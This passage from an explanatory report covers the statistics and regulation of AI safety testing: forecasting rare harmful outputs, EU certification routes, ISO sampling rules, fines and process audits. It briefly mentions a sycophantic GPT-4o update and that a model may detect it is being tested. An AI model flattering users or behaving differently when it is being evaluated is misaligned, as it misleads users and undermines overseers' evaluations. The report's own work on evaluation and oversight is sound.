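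Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear collisions with injuries. These front-to-rear collisions made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### Forecasting failures before they occur

Counting ignores how close a model came to failing. A harmless answer is recorded as a success whether the chance of a harmful one was one in ten or one in a trillion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, use that chance, which they call a prompt's *elicitation probability*, to predict how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set:

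1. They take a small set of prompts, for instance 1,000, from the same source as the prompts expected in use.
2. For each prompt they estimate the elicitation probability, p, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to words or by sampling many answers.
3. They convert each p into the score −ln(−ln p), which rises with p, and keep the ten highest scores.
4. They fit a straight line relating those scores to the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is, and extend the line to larger numbers of prompts.

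Here is a made-up example in which −ln p halves with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

| Prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Chance that the worst prompt produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |

An evaluator who sent each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no harmful answer, although some prompts in a set of 100,000 would be dangerous.

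The method also assumes that the highest scores follow the *Gumbel* pattern from extreme value theory, which many common distributions approach in their tails. It assumes that test prompts and real prompts have the same distribution, and it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model.

Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been off by much more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

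Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because calculating that takes little compute. A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse by sampling whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for a telltale keyword. In that experiment, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

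Later work has concentrated on estimating the elicitation probability of a single prompt when it is too small to measure by ordinary sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses *importance sampling*. The evaluator makes a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers often, and corrects for the difference:

**estimate = average of (probability under the real model ÷ probability under the unsafe version), counting harmless answers as zero**

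If the real model gives a harmful answer one time in a million and the unsafe version does so half the time, each harmful answer in the sample gets a weight of about two millionths. A few hundred samples may then be enough to estimate the real model's rate of harmful answers.

This works only if the unsafe version readily gives every kind of harmful answer that the real model might give. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes what happens when it doesn't. Suppose half of the real model's probability of giving a harmful answer comes from answers that the unsafe version gives only once in a million times. A sample of 1,000 will almost always miss them, and the estimate will be about half the true value. If one does turn up, the estimate will be about 500 times the true value.

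Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do not need the second model. They generate many answers at once from the original and repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure, judging by the model's internal activity. They report that this is more efficient than ordinary sampling on safety tasks. The gain depends on whether the internal signals precede failures. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested several estimators on small models and found that, for the rarest events, some gave estimates of zero and others were consistently too high or too low. They conclude that the choice of estimator should depend on the use. A method that tends to overestimate may be preferable where an underestimate would be much more harmful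 than an overestimate.

These estimates for single prompts don't show how often users will send such prompts. Jones and colleagues account for the variety of prompts in their forecasts, but they have checked these forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test set. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion uses means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Butler and Finelli described the same problem in their own field in 1993, warning that a model that predicts moderate failure rates well may be wrong about very low ones, and that no practical experiment can settle the matter. Unlike aircraft engineers, developers of widely used AI services handle enough requests to compare old forecasts with later failures, as long as their monitors recognise those failures.

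## Certifying a batch or certifying the process

A regulator who can't count a model's rare failures before release can still examine how the developer made it and watch what happens afterwards. Regulators of ordinary products do both, and they use four kinds of certificate:

| What the inspector approves | What the certificate claims | Usual evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | Few units in this lot are defective | A random sample from the lot | It doesn't cover the next lot |
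| A design | Units built to this design meet the standard | A specimen, or the design documents | Production may depart from the design |
| A quality system | The producer has procedures that should prevent or catch defects | Documents, audits and visits | Good procedures can still produce bad units |
| Products already on sale | They still meet the standard | Samples from the market and accident reports | Customers already have the bad units |

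The European Union's Decision 768/2008/EC sets out several such procedures, called *modules*, that lawmakers can choose from when writing product laws. In many modules, a *notified body*, an inspection organisation designated by a national government, does part of the checking.

Under Module F, the manufacturer decides whether the notified body tests every product or a random sample from each lot. If a lot passes, every product in it counts as approved, except any that failed in the sample. If a lot fails, the authorities keep it off the market, and after frequent failures the notified body may stop using samples to judge that manufacturer's products. The manufacturer must present "homogeneous lots". A random sample also supports a claim about a mixed lot as a whole, so this rule mainly protects customers who receive only part of one.

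Under Module B, the body assesses a design by examining a specimen that represents the planned production, the design documents, or both. The manufacturer must then report any change that might affect compliance. Under Module D, the body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system. Module E1 is a version of Module D limited to final inspection and testing, and the body may visit unannounced and test products.

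In Modules A2 and C2, by contrast, an inspection body tests finished products to see whether the manufacturing process "performs within acceptable limits". It takes the products from the factory at random intervals that it chooses. In Deming's terms this is an analytic study, so any conclusion about future output depends on the process staying the same.

After a product is sold, national authorities can make the manufacturer correct, withdraw or recall it. They can do this even to a certified product that meets every requirement, if it turns out to be dangerous.

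### How cars get approval

A car maker in the EU needs approval for both its design and its production process. Under Regulation (EU) 2018/858, a technical service tests vehicles that represent the new type. The approval authority also checks that the factory can make every car match that type, and repeats this *conformity of production* check periodically. Each member state must also test cars already on the market, at least one for every 40,000 new registrations in the previous year.

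A country with 2.8 million registrations therefore has to test 70 cars. If 1% of all cars, scattered at random, had a fault, testing 70 would turn up at least one faulty car about half the time. If the fault is in the design of one model, testing a single car of that model is enough, provided the test can reveal the fault. The laboratory test didn't reveal the fault in Volkswagen's diesels because their design included software to cheat it, so a new car could match the approved type and still pass.

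For a model's weights, comparing hashes settles conformity of production, so most of the uncertainty is about the design.

### The two routes in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a *conformity assessment* before a provider can market a high-risk system, such as one used in recruitment or law enforcement. The Act itself contains two procedures. In the first, which the Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI* reproduces, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation, and verifies that its development process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

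The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the stricter procedure:

1. A notified body assesses the provider's quality management system for design, development and testing.
2. It examines the system's technical documentation, with full access to the training and test data where relevant.
3. It can demand more tests from the provider, and must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory.
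4. It gets access to the trained model and its parameters only if all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.
5. After issuing a certificate, it audits the provider periodically, may test the system again, and decides whether a planned change needs a new assessment.

This combines a design certificate with a quality-system certificate. Neither annex prescribes a sample size or a permitted failure rate, and Levy and Perl's proposed certificate would fill that gap.

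Few providers will have to use the stricter procedure. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, it can apply to biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, but their providers may choose self-assessment if they have fully applied official standards. Providers assess themselves for the other uses on the Act's list of high-risk applications. High-risk AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's own approval procedure, with the Act's requirements added.

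None of these assessments is compulsory yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the starting date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, citing the late arrival of standards and national authorities. According to the law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a draft standard for quality management systems came out in October 2025. Once the EU has adopted it and cited it in the Official Journal, providers who follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

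The same regulation exempts systems that are on the market before those dates until their design changes significantly. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit before the relevant date, it can go on selling others of the same "type and model" without certification. Systems for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exemption treats all units of one design alike, which is reasonable for exact copies. It is less clear what counts as one design in an online service whose weights, prompts and tools change separately.

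### General-purpose models

For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the Act requires no certificate before release. Providers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, and the European Commission can check that they do. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, access to a model and measures to reduce risk. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that its AI Office prefers to start with technical talks.

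Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the provider's employees have in order to evaluate it. The Commission may appoint outside experts, after considering their business ties to AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. It can also require the provider to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity. This keeps the test questions secret from the provider, though the model may still detect that it is being tested.

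In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The rules on cars require a minimum number of market tests, but the Commission can decide how many models to evaluate.

Many providers follow a voluntary code of practice to meet their duties. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to carry out a full risk assessment before release and lighter evaluations at chosen points in a model's life. They needn't repeat earlier assessments that still apply. They must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model unless, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they can't find a qualified evaluator or the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. Similar safety is judged partly by comparable benchmark scores. According to the Future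 of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers needn't publish summaries for models that are "similarly safe or safer" either, so outsiders have less information about these models.

These rules differ in how far they depend on tests of the model itself:

| Rule | Nearest ordinary certificate | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment (Annex VI) | None; the provider makes a declaration | The provider's own documents and tests |
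| Notified body (Annex VII) | Design and quality system | Documents, and tests if the body wants them |
| Exemption for systems already on sale | Design, without an inspection | Continuity with a unit sold earlier |
| Commission evaluations | Products already on sale | Tests of the model, when the Commission orders them |
| "Similarly safe" models | Design, extended to a new model | Continuity with an earlier model |

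The "similarly safe" exception needs the most care. Similar benchmark scores are good evidence of similar capability, but models with nearly equal scores can behave very differently on unusual input, as D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers did. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o did well on the company's standard evaluations. A developer has a much stronger case if it changed little in the recipe and used the same test to measure the risk in question in both models.

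Small differences can also add up. On Epoch AI's index, the average step from one record-holder to the next is about as large as the margin of error of a single score, yet nine such steps separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. Developers should therefore compare each new model with the last one that outsiders evaluated, not with one that was itself exempt.

### Approving changes in advance

If every change invalidates a product's certificate, a developer that updates the product monthly will always be waiting for a new one. In 2022 the US Congress gave the FDA a way to avoid this for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device, and the FDA approves both. For AI software, the plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

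Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes in brain scans, and expects to retrain it for new types of scanner. The plan would specify the data for retraining, the test and the pass mark. If the retrained version passes, the company can release it without a new application. A change outside the plan may need a new application. The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning after sale. A change that the provider specified at the first assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification, so it needs no new assessment.

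In sampling terms, the regulator approves an acceptance plan for lots that don't exist yet. The plan's risks then apply to every update. If each test has a 5% chance of passing an update that is just bad enough to reject, and a company produces twelve such updates in a year, there is a 46% chance that at least one passes. The company also needs fresh test data, because if it keeps reusing one test set, it will gradually start tuning its updates to that set.

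Such a plan works best if a change has a narrow purpose and everyone knows what it might damage. A retrained stroke detector may miss strokes or raise false alarms, and the protocol can measure both. A change to a general-purpose model can have many more side effects, and the developer may not think of them all.

### Earning lighter inspection

Industry also adjusts how strictly it inspects according to the producer's record. ISO 2859-1, the international standard for sampling a continuing series of lots, has three levels of inspection. These are the plans for lots of 1,201 to 3,200 units with an agreed quality limit of 1.5% defective:

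| Inspection | Units tested | Defective units allowed | Lots with 1.5% defective that pass | Lots with 3% | Lots with 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 125 | 5 | 99% | 83% | 12% |
| Tightened | 125 | 3 | 88% | 48% | 2% |
| Reduced | 50 | 3 | 99% | 94% | 53% |

Inspection starts at the normal level. The *switching rules* then work as follows:

- If two out of five or fewer consecutive lots fail, the inspector moves to tightened inspection.
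- Five passes in a row bring the producer back to normal.
- If five lots in total fail under tightened inspection, the inspector stops accepting lots until the producer has improved its process.
- Reduced inspection requires steady production, the responsible authority's consent and an unbroken run of good results. The run is ten lots good enough to pass a stricter plan or, if the plan allows no more than one defective unit, 15 lots that pass.
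- A single failure under reduced inspection ends it.

Together these rules are much stricter than any one plan. A producer whose output is consistently 3% defective would pass normal inspection 83% of the time. But once moved to tightened inspection, it would have an 88% chance of failing five times before passing five times in a row.

Reduced inspection, by contrast, would accept more than half of all lots in which 7% of items are defective. It is safe only if the producer's good record predicts the quality of its next lot. ISO has a separate standard, ISO 2859-2, for isolated lots, which have no such record.

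Frontier models resemble isolated lots. At the recent pace of Anthropic's Opus releases, it would take about three years to release 15 models, and the training methods would be unlikely to stay the same for that long. Even if they did and all 15 models passed, that would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 18% of models trained that way would fail.

A developer that repeats one procedure often, for instance to fine-tune a model for each customer, could collect such a record in weeks. To earn reduced testing, it should have to show:

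- at least 15 consecutive models from an essentially unchanged procedure, each of which passed the same test at the first attempt;
- the results of every candidate it tested, including those it never released;
- any failures that came to light after release.

The ISO rules likewise count only a lot's first inspection, so a producer can't build a record from lots it repaired and resubmitted. The reduction in testing should apply only to the properties the record covers, and should end as soon as a model fails or the developer changes its training method. Some randomly chosen models should still get the full test, since a developer might otherwise become less careful once it qualified for reduced testing.

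### What a failure costs the producer

A producer's behaviour also depends on what happens when it fails. In Newton's account, a Master of the Mint whose coins were light but within the remedy simply owed the King the difference. If repayment is the only consequence, a dishonest Master has nothing to lose by trying. If g is the gain from cheating, d the chance of detection and F a fine on top of repayment, the Master gains g with probability 1 − d and loses F with probability d. Cheating doesn't pay if

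**F > g × (1 − d)/d**

The mint that made a million sovereigns 0.2 grains too light gained gold weighing as much as about 1,600 coins. If the chance of detection were 90%, a fine of 178 coins would deter it. At 50%, the fine would have to exceed 1,600 coins, and at 10%, 14,400.

Heavy fines are hard on honest producers if the test makes mistakes. Suppose an honest mint fails the trial with probability a. The fine then deters cheating only to the extent that cheating makes failure more likely, so the condition becomes F > g × (1 − d)/(d − a). If d is 10% and a is 5%, the fine must exceed 28,800 coins, and an honest mint would pay an average of 1,440 coins per trial, nearly as much as a cheat could gain. A more accurate test is therefore fairer than a larger fine, and an inspector should retest before imposing a fine.

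The same reasoning applies to the Commission's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover. Suppose all revenue is profit, and a developer skips some safety tests to release a model early, earning an extra 10% of one month's revenue, or 0.83% of a year's. If it keeps that money, the maximum fine deters it only if the chance of being fined is above 28%. If the Commission also withdraws the model from the market and the developer loses a month's revenue, a chance of about 7% is enough. The power to withdraw a model may therefore be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

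Rejection before release protects the public best, but what the producer loses varies. A chip maker loses the rejected chips, while a model's developer loses time and can often train the model further and resubmit it. Under Annex VII, a provider whose system fails because of its training data must retrain it before applying again. If a released model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can repair it for all users at once. OpenAI, for example, began to withdraw its sycophantic update within four days. Nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded, so inspection before release matters much more for those models.

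Deterrence works only on faults that a producer knows about or could find. If fines depend on which faults are discovered, they may even discourage a developer from looking. The code of practice addresses part of this problem by not treating a serious incident report as an admission of wrongdoing. Penalising obstruction separately also helps. If a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model and refuses an inspection, the AI Office can impose daily payments of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover.

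### Good procedures and bad models

The best argument for certifying the process comes from aviation. The DO-178 standard requires developers of aircraft software to document and trace every stage of their work. According to Levy and Perl, no recorded commercial aircraft crash was caused by a failure in software certified under the standard. Butler and Finelli showed that testing alone could never have demonstrated such reliability in advance.

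However, the record depends on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor reading by pushing the nose down, as its designers had specified. Careful procedures can ensure that software meets its specification, but they don't guarantee that the specification is right. Developers of AI models can't even write down most of the behaviour they want, let alone trace it to particular lines of code.

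A certified factory can still make a disastrous product. For certification under ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, an auditor compares a company's quality manual with the standard and then observes whether staff follow it. *Quality Management Systems*, a textbook chapter, repeats the statistician Douglas Montgomery's criticism that such audits focused too much on documents and too little on results. Montgomery's example is a Bridgestone/Firestone plant certified under QS9000, the car industry's version of the standard. Failures of the company's tyres led to nearly 300 deaths and a recall of more than 6.5 million tyres. One case isn't enough to tell whether certified plants do better or worse than others.

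Repeated training runs have shown that an AI training procedure can produce models with different weaknesses even when it is followed perfectly. OpenAI's review of the GPT-4o update would probably have looked thorough to an auditor, though a good auditor might have asked why no release test measured sycophancy. Sampling the existing test results could not have revealed that gap, which is a good reason to audit the process as well as the model.

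The auditor can also use sampling to find out whether the procedures work. Under Modules A2 and C2, an inspection body tests a factory's finished products partly to judge the manufacturer's own checks. At an AI company, an auditor could draw 59 graded outputs at random from the developer's safety tests and grade them again. If all 59 grades are right, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the developer's grades are wrong. The auditor could also give the developer's testers models with planted faults. If the testers find ten out of ten independent faults, the auditor can be 95% confident that they catch at least 74% of faults of that kind. The result doesn't extend to kinds of fault that the auditor didn't plant.
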